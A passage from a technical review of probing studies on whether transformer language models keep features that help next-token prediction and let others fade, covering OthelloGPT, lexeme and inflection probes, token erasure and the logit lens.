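Here $r_\theta$ is the state under the current weights, $r_{\theta^*}$ is the state under the final weights, and the angle brackets denote the component along $w$. The influence of one part of the gradient is the rate at which a small step along that part shrinks $R$, summed over the training run.

Suppose the finished model gives the feature a value of 2 on some text and the half-trained model gives it 1, so $R$ is 0.5. One step then raises the value by 0.1, of which 0.07 comes from the direct part and 0.03 from the pre-cached part. $R$ falls by about 0.1 (exactly 0.095; the approximation improves as steps get smaller), and the method attributes 0.07 to direct learning and 0.03 to pre-caching. For Adam, the usual optimizer, the method keeps a separate running average of each part.

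The approach was tested on two toy tasks with two-layer models. In the first, each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten tokens drawn from the most frequent so far. The model must track which token is most frequent to predict the second ten, but this doesn't help it predict the first ten, which are random. In the second task, the output is whichever token most often followed "A" in the random part, so the model must identify each token that comes right after an "A".

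During the random part, probes read these features worst in models that had neither pre-caching nor circuit sharing (which was prevented by giving the first ten positions their own weights). Restoring either one made the features easier to read. On the second task, models without pre-caching got about 76% of first outputs right, compared with 99–100% for the others. The task takes two attention layers, one to mark the tokens and another to collect the marks. Without pre-caching, nothing trains the first layer to make marks that only the second will use.

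The influence scores mostly agreed. In the first task, the shared part dominated during the random tokens, and the direct part became dominant at the tenth token, where the feature becomes useful. In the second task, pre-caching built the feature in models with separate weights for the two halves, but ordinary models showed no clear pattern, perhaps because they had learned a shortcut.

### Othello

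The board game Othello cleanly separates features that help predict the next token from features that don't. Players take turns placing pieces on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing pieces they trap. Researchers trained transformers, known as OthelloGPT, on transcripts that list only the squares played, and found that probes can recover the colours of the pieces from the models' states. Later work found that this representation of the board is fragile, especially for positions that differ but allow the same moves.

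Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer version on about five million random games. They counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its piece would change the set of legal next moves. Probes read useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The influence scores show why the model learns both kinds, and why it learns one of them better:

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares (95% interval) | Useless squares (95% interval) |
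|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct influence is clearly positive only for the useful squares. Influence for the useless squares comes from the other two parts, mostly the shared one, and is smaller overall.

Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to testing the hypothesis, because its features are all of one kind and its probes are the same. Salience is also nearly constant, since a token names the square just played and carries almost no information about the colours elsewhere on the board. Rofin and colleagues think the gap grows because the deepest layers respond more to direct influence, which is consistent with the pre-cached part disappearing in the top layers.

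However, the gap would also grow if useful squares became clearer with depth while the others stayed as they were, so it does not show that useless squares fade. Useful squares could also be easier to track for another reason, such as having changed colour less often. The result comes from a single training run, and the influence scores cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move.

### Syntax and Gemma 2

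Rofin and colleagues probed the four-layer story models for ten parts of speech and ten grammatical roles. Blocking pre-caching made these models much worse at predicting text but barely changed how well probes could read the syntax. Direct influence on both groups of features was significantly larger than pre-cached influence at all four layers. Features for simple syntax evidently form because they help predict the next token.

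A token's place in the original story was the exception among the features tested, because pre-caching influenced it more than direct learning did in the two middle layers. The models received only 64-token excerpts from random points in the stories, so they had to infer a token's place from the content.

This supports one premise of the hypothesis, that grammatical features help predict the next token. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test with the usual labels. If parts of speech and grammatical roles are all useful, they differ little in usefulness, so the test needs other kinds of features.

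Large models cost too much to retrain, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a state down into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. They removed one feature at one token in layer 15 and measured how far the model's predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $d$:

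$$Q = \frac{\text{sum of } d \text{ over later predictions}}{d \text{ for the next token}}$$

$Q$ is low when a feature acts mainly on the next token and high when it acts mainly on later ones. Across 14,565 features, $Q$ ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. A feature for the article "An", which restricts how the next word can begin, scored 0.011. A feature for class and method definitions in code scored highest. Scores in the thousands require a denominator close to zero, so they are better for identifying features with almost no effect on the next token than for measuring the size of the effect on later tokens.

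Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. The standard deviation of $\log Q$ was 1.63 for this group and 1.23 for the rest.

Rofin and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the same states. These maps relied less on high-$Q$ features than on low-$Q$ ones. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation, in which a state's hints about future words come largely from features that serve the next token.

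All of these measurements come from one layer, so they cannot show which features last. But we can use $Q$ to test the hypothesis. If it is right, low-$Q$ features should remain readable between layer 15 and the output, and high-$Q$ features should fade.

### A strict criterion and its failures

If pre-caching and circuit sharing can build features that predicting the next token does not require, a strict version of the hypothesis should fail. In mid-2026 a researcher tested one such version, the "N-criterion" (N for necessity), which holds that the residual stream encodes a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires it. The researcher trained transformers of 0.27 to 13 million parameters on seven kinds of sequence, none of them natural language. For the last two kinds, mazes and web server logs, the researcher published the predictions before training the models.

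The main measure was a probe's score on the trained model minus its score on an untrained model of the same design. The results below are averages over five training runs.

| Sequence | Feature | Prediction | Gap over untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello games | Board state | Present | +0.344 |
| Bach | Chord | Weakly present | +0.089 |
| Bach | Beat within the measure | Absent | +0.006 |
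| Routes through three cities | Location on a grid | Present | +0.51 to +0.55 |
| Chains of rearrangements of eight items | Net rearrangement so far | Present | +0.053 |
| Mazes | Starting cell | Absent (at most 0.10) | +0.152 |
| Server logs | Size of the first response | Present (at least 0.10) | +0.168 |
| Server logs | Count of large responses so far | Absent (at most 0.10) | +0.220 |

The early results looked encouraging, particularly the absence of the beat, which the model does not need for predicting the next pitch. But some of the results were not strong evidence. Most of the location information for city routes was already in the input embeddings, because neighbouring places appear near each other in the training routes. The small gap for rearrangements was statistically significant but hard to draw conclusions from.

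The predictions published in advance then failed. The next step through a maze depends on the current cell and the goal, so the trained model was not expected to represent the starting cell. But a probe for the starting cell scored 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one. The trained model was also expected to represent a measure of distance in the maze, but it did not.

After the maze result, the researcher kept usefulness as the main driver but added a second mechanism, carry-through, in which attention copies tokens from distinctive positions forward whether or not they are useful. For the server logs, this account correctly predicted that the size of the first response would be present. It also predicted that useless features the model would have to compute along the way, such as a running count, would be absent, but the count was present, with a gap of +0.29. The count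 rises with position in the session, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone, but controlling for position only reduced the gap to +0.22.

By the researcher's count, carry-through passed both tests set for it in advance, and the claim about usefulness failed all three of its tests. The count overstates the evidence for carry-through, because the maze result suggested the idea and only the test on server logs used new data.

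The failures are also weaker evidence than they appear. The researcher judged which features were useless by reasoning about each task, not by measuring how much they helped prediction. A session that has already produced several large responses may well be more likely to produce another. If so, the count is useful and its presence fits the criterion. The maze case is stronger evidence, but a score of 0.20 means that the starting cell was only faintly readable. The tests checked only whether a feature was present at some layer, so even a clear failure would not show whether useful features last longer than useless ones.

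The researcher also acknowledged that the models were tiny, an AI model wrote most of the code, and the control for position was an afterthought. For the mazes and server logs, the researcher checked only that the models' overall prediction error was reasonable, not that their predictions followed the rules of the domain. The researcher gave carry-through itself about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious attempt to refute it, and made no claim about large language models.

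### Is carry-through more than the residual stream?

The researcher also gave about 40% to the objection that carry-through merely restates how a residual stream keeps early information by default.

The objection is right about information that stays at one position, and Wu and colleagues found a clear example. In their sine task, the final state at each position still contained $\sin(10x_n)$, although by then no later position could read it. The final state also contained many of the raw input numbers. These leftovers lay along different directions from the answer, so they didn't have to affect the unembedding's output. With only two layers, the model had little opportunity to remove anything.

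Residual connections alone cannot carry the size of a first response to the end of a session, because only attention moves information between positions. An untrained transformer has the same residual connections, and the same attention blocks with random weights, so any copying due to the architecture alone should appear in both models and largely cancel out of the gap between them. The gap of +0.168 suggests that training increased the copying, or at least made the copied information easier to read. Circuit sharing could be responsible, because a head that learns to fetch early tokens where they help will also fetch them where they don't.

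The same name therefore covers two effects. Features persist within a position by default, but models also learn to copy them between positions, and this copying needs a separate explanation.

Models with more layers do not simply preserve features by default, even within a position. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added vectors to the residual stream of a 12-layer GPT-2-style model and measured how much of their direction remained at the output. Vectors added before the second layer kept about a tenth, while those added in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. According to Oskin, the bottom two layers erase the input token from the directions that the unembedding reads and store it along other directions.

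Oskin also found that a fixed linear map of the incoming state accounts for about 74% of what a typical layer adds to the stream, measured by length, and that a pure rotation accounts for 63%. This suggests that the layers of a deep model rotate much of the early information into new directions, where a new probe trained at each layer would still find it.

### Does the rest of a state serve later tokens?

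If a state holds more features than its own prediction needs, the extra ones might serve later positions. Oskin tested this by removing most of what a model computes at a single position. The test covered 46,080 components, each a feed-forward neuron or a single channel of an attention head. For each prediction, Oskin identified the "circuit", the smallest set of components that supplies 90% of the net push towards the predicted token, typically 57 components. Oskin then removed everything outside the circuit at that position and compared the damage with that from keeping 57 random components instead.

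Keeping the circuit rather than a random set made a large difference to the token being predicted but almost none to later tokens. The predicted token's lead over the closest competing token fell by 10.84 logits with the circuit and by 36.18 with the random set. Over the next 16 tokens, the loss rose by 0.090 with the circuit and 0.071 with the random set. For individual predictions, the ratio between the two increases was typically 0.98 or 0.99, even 512 tokens later. Across nine models, the median ratio ranged from 0.73 to 1.07.

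Oskin's test shows that the components behind the current prediction are no more valuable to later tokens than randomly chosen ones. It doesn't support Oskin's further conclusion that the rest of the model is not mainly holding work for later tokens. Both versions of the test remove more than 99.8% of the components at the position, so if the rest of the model stored something for later tokens, both would destroy it about equally and the ratio would still be close to 1.

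The rise in loss is more informative than the ratio. Removing nearly everything computed at one position made later predictions only slightly worse. The input embedding stayed in place, so later positions still had access to the word's identity, and to all the other positions as usual. A more direct test would remove only the components that write a particular feature and lie outside the circuit, then measure which later predictions get worse.

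### A feature that drops at the last layer

Most of these experiments show useless features forming or persisting, but don't follow them through every layer of a full-sized language model. Drori followed one through Llama-3.2-1B in a brief experiment, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*. The feature is how well the model predicted the current token, measured by the logit it gave that token one position earlier. Drori fitted a linear map from the state at each layer to this logit. In the second half of the model, the map explained more than 60% of the variance, except at the last layer, where it explained less.

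The hypothesis predicts this pattern if the feature helps later positions more than it helps with the next token. It may not, because a surprising token may signal that the text has become hard to predict, which would be useful for predicting the next token. The experiment also did not control for the token itself. Common words tend to receive high logits, so a map could do fairly well just by identifying the current word, and word identity also becomes harder to read in late layers. Fitting the same map to the input embeddings would show how much of the 60% comes from the word alone, and so whether the drop at the last layer involves the accuracy of the prediction.

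## Word identity and inflection across the layers

The broadest evidence that seems to favour the hypothesis comes from comparing a word's lexeme ("walk" for "walked") with its inflection (the past tense). Across 25 models, Li and Subramani found that the lexeme becomes harder to read with depth, while inflection stays easy to read. The hypothesis predicts this pattern if inflection matters more than the lexeme for predicting the next token. But Li and Subramani did not test this, and the two probing tasks differ in other ways that could produce the same contrast.

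### The contrast in 25 models

The English data consist of 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives in 8,415 sentences from GUM, a corpus of annotated texts. Each word has one of 7,848 lexeme labels and one of eight inflection labels: singular or plural for nouns; base, past or third person for verbs; and positive, comparative or superlative for adjectives. Li and Subramani trained a linear probe and a small MLP probe on 70% of the words, used 10% to choose settings, and tested them on the remaining 20%.

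Twenty of the models were tested in English. The other five are small single-language models for Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish. The multilingual models Qwen2.5 and mT5 were also tested in those languages. The table gives the linear probe's accuracy for seven of the English models.

| Model | Inflection: input | Middle | Last | Lexeme: input | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
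| BERT Base | 0.934 | 0.977 | 0.951 | 0.858 | 0.665 | 0.507 |
| DeBERTa V3 Large | 0.939 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.673 | 0.309 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.939 | 0.971 | 0.909 | 0.840 | 0.671 | 0.530 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.942 | 0.974 | 0.953 | 0.980 | 0.865 | 0.772 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.936 | 0.963 | 0.948 | 0.944 | 0.694 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.912 | 0.974 | 0.962 | 0.864 | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.915 | 0.966 | 0.958 | 0.916 | 0.769 | 0.781 |

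In all 20 English models, lexeme accuracy is lower at the last layer than at the input, while inflection accuracy at the last layer is at least 0.909. Instruction-tuned models give results similar to their base models'. Inflection becomes easier to read between the input and the middle layers, probably because context resolves ambiguous forms such as "cut", which can be present or past.

Lexeme and inflection are both easy to read from the input embedding, as measured by accuracy. In Pythia, the lexeme is easier to read than inflection but fades much more across the layers. This counts against the idea that features last because the word marks them plainly, and against carry-through as the whole explanation, since carry-through alone would tend to preserve both features.

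Part of the inflection score may come from identifying the part of speech, which the eight labels also reveal because only nouns can be plural and only verbs can be past. Using only the part of speech and always choosing its most common inflection would give 72.7% accuracy. The real scores are well above that, so the last layer must hold more than the part of speech, but number and tense contribute less to them than an accuracy of 95% suggests.

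### What the control task changes

In Llama 3.1 8B, inflection selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on random word labels, rises from 0.041 at the input to 0.497 at the last layer. Accuracy on the real labels improves by only 0.05. The rest of the rise comes from accuracy on the random labels, which falls from 0.871 to 0.465. As with ELMo, the rise mainly reflects fading word identity rather than a better representation of inflection.

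The published tables give selectivity at five depths, which allows a rough estimate of retention, the share of peak selectivity that remains at the last layer. For the linear probe, median retention across the 20 English models is 0.99 for inflection and 0.79 for lexemes. This gap is in the direction of the hypothesis but modest. Lexeme selectivity also peaks at only 0.06 to 0.18, so small errors change retention a lot. In Pythia, lexeme accuracy falls from 0.980 to 0.772 even though lexeme retention is 1.

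Lexeme selectivity can be low even when a model represents lexemes well, because a lexeme label is nearly as arbitrary as the random labels of the control task. A probe can learn that the form "dog" has the label "dog" only by seeing the pair in training. The real task is easier than the control only when several forms share a lexeme, because learning "walk" then helps the probe somewhat with "walked". In the Chinese data, almost every lexeme has a single form, and lexeme selectivity is zero at every depth. For Qwen2.5 7B, peak selectivity rises with the number of forms per lexeme, from 0.113 in German through English and French to 0.222 in Russian. Turkish is an exception, with the most forms per lexeme but a peak of only 0.014. Accuracy is therefore the more informative measure for lexemes, even though it rewards memorizing words.

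### Would usefulness predict this contrast?

The assumption that inflection is the more useful feature is questionable. Based on how often each label occurs in the English data, inflection has an entropy of about 2.4 bits, so it can provide at most 2.4 bits of information about the next token. The lexeme has thousands of possible values and a much higher limit. For example, "on" is very likely to follow "depends" but usually doesn't follow "walks", even though both verbs have the same inflection. If features survived according to how much information they gave about the next token, the lexeme might well outlast inflection.

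A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the model no longer needs "depends" once its late layers have turned it into a high score for "on". But the same reasoning applies to inflection. Once the model scores "are" above "is" after "dogs", it no longer needs the information that "dogs" is plural.

The reply works better if the last state mostly encodes a prediction and the probe reads features off that prediction. Plural nouns have similar continuations, which differ from those of singular nouns, so a probe can detect the plural from a state that encodes "are" and "were" as likely next tokens. "Walked" and "strolled" have nearly the same continuations, so the prediction alone would not distinguish them. If so, a last-layer probe should confuse lexemes that lead to similar next words but still distinguish "depends" from "walks". Li and Subramani broke errors down by part of speech and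 inflection, but not by how similar the continuations are, so this remains untested.

BERT and DeBERTa are a bigger difficulty because neither is trained to predict the next token, yet both show the contrast. DeBERTa loses more lexeme accuracy than any other English model. The need to predict the next token therefore can't be what weakens word identity in these two models. Training to use context may have this effect under several objectives. The result is also hard to reconcile with the small masked model that Voita and colleagues trained, in which information about the input token rose again in the top two layers.

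### Thousands of labels against eight

The most obvious objection is that the lexeme probe has 7,848 possible labels, while the inflection probe has eight. Each lexeme has only about seven examples, including those held out for testing, and the probe cannot predict a lexeme that was absent from its training data. The inflection probe can apply the patterns it learns to new words. A slight blurring of the states could therefore cause many lexeme errors without affecting inflection predictions, even if the model discarded equal amounts of information about both.

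Rare inflections are also harder to identify. Averaged over the layers of GPT-2 Small, the linear probe identified 96% of singular nouns but only 75% of superlatives, which make up 0.5% of the data.

Comparing languages gives a rough check on the objection. The table shows linear-probe results for Qwen2.5 7B, with languages ordered by number of lexemes. The results start a quarter of the way through the model because the input embedding often doesn't identify a word that is split into several tokens. In Russian, lexeme accuracy rises from 0.315 at the input to 0.960 at quarter depth, after attention has gathered the earlier pieces of the word.

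| Language | Lexemes | Lexeme accuracy: quarter depth | Last layer | Fall | Inflection accuracy: quarter depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 3,776 | 0.974 | 0.777 | 0.197 | 0.917 | 0.839 |
| English | 7,848 | 0.952 | 0.781 | 0.171 | 0.977 | 0.958 |
| Chinese | 11,184 | 0.983 | 0.776 | 0.207 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| French | 13,804 | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.229 | 0.966 | 0.945 |
| Russian | 20,943 | 0.960 | 0.696 | 0.264 | 0.977 | 0.954 |
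| German | 24,140 | 0.942 | 0.651 | 0.291 | 0.949 | 0.935 |

Except in Turkish, the decline grows with the number of lexemes, and the order of the languages is almost the same in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The number of lexemes may not be the cause, because the languages also differ in grammar and in how much training data the model had in each, but the pattern is what we would expect if part of the decline came from having more lexemes to distinguish. Turkish is also the only language here in which inflection clearly declines after the early layers.

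The control task for inflection, however, is evidence that word identity becomes harder to use in deeper layers, even when the number of labels, the words and the probe are the same as for inflection. In Hewitt and Liang's design, which Li and Subramani follow, the random labels come from the same set as the real ones, so the English control also has eight labels. Accuracy on this control, which depends on recognizing the word, falls from the input to the last layer in all 20 English models, by about 0.41 in Llama 3.1 8B, while accuracy on the real labels holds steady.

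The comparison still isn't even, because each random label covers unrelated words, which are hard to separate with a linear probe, whereas words with the same inflection have something in common. How the labels group the words matters more than the number of labels. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scores 0.632 on the lexeme control, which has thousands of labels, but only 0.465 on the eight-label control, presumably because each lexeme label covers only one or two forms.

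The different baselines don't explain the trend either. Always answering "singular" scores 36.2% on inflection, far more than always answering with any one lexeme would score on lexemes. But even if we rescale inflection accuracy so that this guess counts as zero, it falls only from 0.90 to 0.86 in GPT-2 Small, while lexeme accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.53.

None of these controls tests word identity with a task as easy as the inflection task. A fairer test would use a probe to identify which of eight common verbs a word is a form of, with equal numbers of examples, and measure its accuracy at each layer.

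### Lost or stored differently

Halfway through Qwen2.5 1.5B, the linear probe identifies the lexeme 61% of the time and the MLP probe 90%. Most of the information the linear probe misses is still in the residual stream, but encoded nonlinearly.

At the last layer, the MLP probe scores lower than the linear probe in 13 of the 20 English models. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP scores 0.075 and the linear probe scores 0.530. A more flexible probe should not do worse on the same states, so this gap reflects the probe and not the model. The MLP compresses each state through 64 neurons before choosing among thousands of lexemes, and its training may also have failed on some layers. Its steep declines near the output are therefore poor evidence that the model loses lexeme information there.

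Li and Subramani first posted their study in June 2025. In an earlier version, which covered 16 models in English only, they concluded that later layers encode lexemes in an increasingly non-linear way, because the MLP was more accurate there. In the 2026 conference paper, they compare the probes by selectivity instead, find that the MLP rarely has an advantage, and attribute much of its extra accuracy to memorization. That is a fair reason not to credit the MLP with finding linguistic structure, but a probe that successfully memorizes words still shows that the model's states distinguish one word from another.

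The earlier version also used a third probe, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its accuracy on inflection ranged from 0.65 to 0.90 and declined with depth. Random forests split on one number of the state at a time and handle information spread over many numbers badly, so the decline may reflect how inflection is encoded more than how much information about it remains. Still, inflection stays readable with only some probes.

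### Attention outputs, compression and steering

Li and Subramani also probed the attention output at each layer, averaged over the heads. Probes on the residual stream were more accurate for both features. We would expect this if much of the information persists by default. However, averaging the heads mixes signals that the model keeps separate, which alone could make the attention probes less accurate.

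The abstract of the 2026 paper suggests that models lose word identity but gain "compact, predictive representations". The evidence for compactness comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which states vary most. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 1.5B, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance. Llama 3.1 8B needs 2,051 directions to reach the same share.

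More compressed models do not necessarily lose more word identity. Pythia 6.9B is more compressed than Llama 3.1 8B, but halfway through the model the linear probe identifies 86.5% of lexemes, compared with 79.6% in Llama. This is probably because some models have a few enormous values in their middle layers. The appendix reports values up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only up to 30 to 40 in Llama and OLMo 2. One huge value dominates the variance without erasing the information in the other values, so this kind of compression is weak evidence about which features the model has kept.

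The steering experiment tried to change a word's apparent inflection. For each inflection $i$, Li and Subramani took the average state $\mu_i$ and subtracted a multiple of the average for the other inflections:

$$s_i = \mu_i - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\mu_j$$

Here $C$ is the set of inflections and $\lambda$ sets the strength, from 1 to 100. The experiment added this vector to the states of 1,000 test words and checked whether the linear probe's prediction changed. In most models, it changed 98% to 100% of the time at every depth.

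The abstract reports weaker steering in strongly compressed middle layers, but the detailed results in the appendix don't show this. The only clear weakening they report is in DeBERTa, about three quarters of the way through the model, and DeBERTa is not among the strongly compressed models. The test shows only that pushing a state far enough along directions that separate the inflections changes the output of a probe that reads those directions. It did not measure the model's next-token predictions, so it cannot show that the model uses inflection.

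### Word identity weakens during training

Results from partly trained models are more useful for testing the hypothesis, because they separate the effects of training from those of the architecture. Li and Subramani probed checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from step 5,000 to step 734,000, and of Pythia 6.9B from step 1 to step 111,000. In both models, lexeme accuracy was higher at early checkpoints than at late ones, while inflection accuracy stayed high throughout.

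The residual connections are the same at every checkpoint, so the decline in word identity must come from what the model learns, which suggests an indirect pressure against word identity. The flat curve for inflection is harder to interpret. A probe can read inflection from the input embedding with over 90% accuracy, so a barely trained model could simply be carrying it through from there. Inflection may survive later training because it is useful for predicting the next token, or because an eight-way pattern shared by thousands of words is harder to disrupt than the identity of each word.

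### A fall, a recovery and another fall

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (June 2026) used probes to identify the exact input token at different layers of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce text embeddings. "Walk" and "walked" counted as different answers. Token identity was easy to read in the first layers, hardest around the middle, easier again later, and harder once more near the output. By contrast, a steady decline would fit a simpler account in which each layer moves further from the input and closer to the prediction.

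Newer models follow the same pattern in Li and Subramani's figures. In Gemma 2 2B, lexeme accuracy is 0.694 at half depth, 0.792 at three quarters and 0.728 at the end. Accuracy rises and then falls in this way in nine of their ten English results for Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, but it declines steadily in the older GPT-2, BERT and Pythia models.

A recovery shows that either the middle layers did not destroy the information at that position or attention could retrieve it. Only the last drop occurs where we would expect it from the argument about the last layer, since the first occurs far too early to be explained by clearing the final state for the next token.

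The lexicality study also tested whether wording still affects how states are arranged. It compared a sentence such as "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" with a paraphrase ("The building contains the parked motorcycle") and a distractor that keeps the wording but changes the meaning ("A motorcycle is parked outside of a building"). A model passes if its states for the sentence and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to its state for the distractor. Failures were most common around the middle layers and became rarer later, but on this set they were still frequent near the output. The embedding models, which are trained to capture similarity of meaning, also did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed.

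Wording affected similarity most at about the depth where the token probe performed worst, so poor probe performance does not mean that the token has stopped influencing the state.

The failures in late layers also don't show that models keep word identity for no purpose. "Parked inside of a building" and "parked outside of a building" have very similar continuations, so a state devoted entirely to predicting the next token would place them close together. It might place the paraphrase further away because the paraphrase ends on a different word. The test measures a failure to represent meaning, which next-token prediction does not directly penalize.

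In a further experiment, wording also affected the model's output. After an edit to one fact stored in a model's weights, the top prediction changed for 56.6% of prompts about other facts that were worded like the edited prompt, and for 49.3% of prompts that were worded differently. The difference is small compared with the disruption the edit caused in both groups, but it is consistent with the earlier results.

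### Token erasure

An older result offers an explanation for the early loss that doesn't involve the next token. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied names and words that span several tokens, such as "Star Wars". Models tend to gather information about such a name at its last token, so the team expected the state at "Wars" to contain a record of "Star". They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b to recover the current and preceding tokens. Around layer 10, both became harder to recover at the last token of a name or of a split word like "intermittent".

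Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word. "Northeastern" may reach the model as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", which have little to do with its meaning. Once the model has recognized the word, the pieces are no longer useful. The researchers then used the erasure effect to search text for other sequences that the model might treat as units. The search missed many known multi-token words, but most of the sequences it found were plausible.

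This explanation fits the Russian results, in which whole-word identity becomes much easier to read over the first quarter of the model as the pieces fade. It can't explain the later decline of the lexeme, because the lexeme is what the pieces were combined to form. DeBERTa also splits only 2.2% of the English words, yet it has the steepest decline of all.

### Turning from the current token to the next

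Another way to look for the influence of next-token prediction is to find where a token's state stops resembling that token and starts resembling the next one. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, did this with the logit lens on 1,000 Wikipedia sequences. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B, which has the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Sharing the matrix is a separate reason why late layers would cancel the current token.

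In an example from an article on the Fourier transform, the early layers mostly decoded to the current token, and layers 21 to 26 decoded to the next word or something close to it. Many of the layers in between decoded to words with no clear connection to either. The change came at different depths for different tokens. At layer 20, the lens still showed "musical" for the token "musical", but for "chord" it had already shown "itself" and then the next word, "into".

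To avoid relying on the single best match, Lys and colleagues also measured how far each state lay along the line from the current token's embedding to the next token's. In Gemma 2 2B, the balance shifted toward the next token around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar shift at different depths.

The state still encodes the current word as it shifts towards predicting the next token. At the last layer of the same Gemma model, Li and Subramani's linear probe still identified the lexeme 73% of the time. Much of the word's identity must therefore lie along directions that the logit lens does not show.

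Lys and colleagues suspected that leftover information about the current token interferes with predicting the next one, so they tried weakening the residual connection. They trained small GPT-2-style models in which one layer multiplied the incoming stream by a factor below 1 before adding its own output. Doing this at the first layer, where the stream is still just the token's embedding, improved the validation loss. When the model could learn where to apply the reduction, it learned to apply it at the last layer, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on all four test sets.

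The learned factor suggests that a model gains slightly from scaling down old content just before the output. But the factor shrinks everything in the stream, useful or not, which also gives more weight to what the last layer writes. The improvement could come from that extra weight as easily as from removing the current token.

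## Other linguistic features that last or fade, model by model

The lexeme and inflection probes differ in so many ways that we can learn little about usefulness from their results. Researchers have also followed other features through the layers, including writing style, tense, word order, idioms and ratings of a word's meaning. Comparing features within one model holds the architecture and training data fixed. Following one feature across several models shows what happens when the training objective changes, and whether models with the same objective give similar results.

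### A user's style and a name

People can reveal their gender to a chatbot through how they phrase a request or the name they sign. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compared how well a model represents these two cues. They had GPT-4 rewrite real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, each in two styles. One used features that earlier research had found to be more common in women's English: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other avoided them. In one experiment, each request also included an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name.

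The probes took as input Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average state over all the tokens in a request. Accuracy for style peaked at 0.988 at layer 5 and stayed above 0.960 through the last layer, layer 28. Accuracy for the name's gender also peaked at layer 5, at 0.717, and was between 0.61 and 0.68 in most later layers. Guessing gives 0.5, so the margin above chance stayed at 94% or more of its peak for style, and at 51% to 83% in most later layers for the name's gender.

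Requests written in a style associated with women drew plainer and less formal responses, while the gender of the name had virtually no effect. Style therefore both changed the output and lasted, as the hypothesis predicts. The name is useful mainly at the end of the letter, where an attention head can fetch it from an earlier layer.

However, averaging over tokens could explain much of the gap. Style affects words throughout a request, but a name takes up only one or two tokens, so its signal almost disappears in an average over 40. Averaging would make the name harder to read at every layer, so it doesn't explain why the score falls after layer 5.

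The study also gives no usable measure of salience. All the probes scored about 0.5 on the input embeddings, which is odd, because an average of the embeddings should show whether a request contains "maybe" or "we". The study measures usefulness by the effect on whole responses, not on the next token. The paper reports GPT-4's responses by default, so the result for names may not come from the model that was probed.

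Steering gives more direct evidence about Llama. When Van Koevering and Field pushed its layer-5 states along the style probe's direction, its output became more hesitant. This worked only within a narrow range of strengths, beyond which the text stopped making sense.

### Ratings of words

Tikhomirova and Wulff ran the same kind of probe for 58 features of English words, which allows a broader comparison. These include how often a word occurs, how concrete or pleasant its meaning is, when people learn it and how fast they recognize it. Each probe used 4,000 words drawn at random from a set of 9,966.

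Word frequency and similar features tended to peak in earlier layers, while pleasantness, concreteness and other aspects of meaning tended to peak in later ones. The hypothesis could explain this order. An unpleasant word makes other unpleasant words more likely nearby, but a word's frequency may add little information beyond the word's identity. However, features that the model can compute from the word alone would probably peak early whether or not they help predict the next token.

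The order of the features is more reliable than their exact depths. Probing words on their own instead of in sentences changed the results about as much as switching to another model did.

### Word order in Greek

In Greek, case endings show who did what to whom, so a verb can come before or after its subject. A Greek relative clause can have the word order "the teacher that the student praised" or "the teacher that praised the student", and in both the student did the praising. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could tell these orders apart in Llama-Krikri-8B, a Greek version of Llama 3.1 8B.

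On 128 sentences, the probes did best in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the final ones. A set of 1,024 sentences and two related models gave similar results. The hypothesis predicts this pattern for states near the end of the sentence. The main verb follows the clause in both versions, so by then the order inside the clause is of little use. But within the clause, the order matters a lot, because when the verb comes first, its subject has to follow.

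At each layer, the probes received only four numbers summarising the states after the start of the clause: their mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis (the last two describe the shape of a distribution). A single state in this model has 4,096 numbers. The fall towards chance shows that the four summaries no longer distinguish the two orders, but a probe on the whole state might still distinguish them.

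Zacharopoulos and colleagues argue that late layers recode the unusual verb-first order as the usual one. They trained a probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on earlier layers, where it labelled 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as having the usual order. It also gave that label to 98.0% of the sentences that did have the usual order, so its accuracy was 49.3%. The probe labelled almost every sentence "usual", which may only mean that its threshold doesn't suit the earlier layers.

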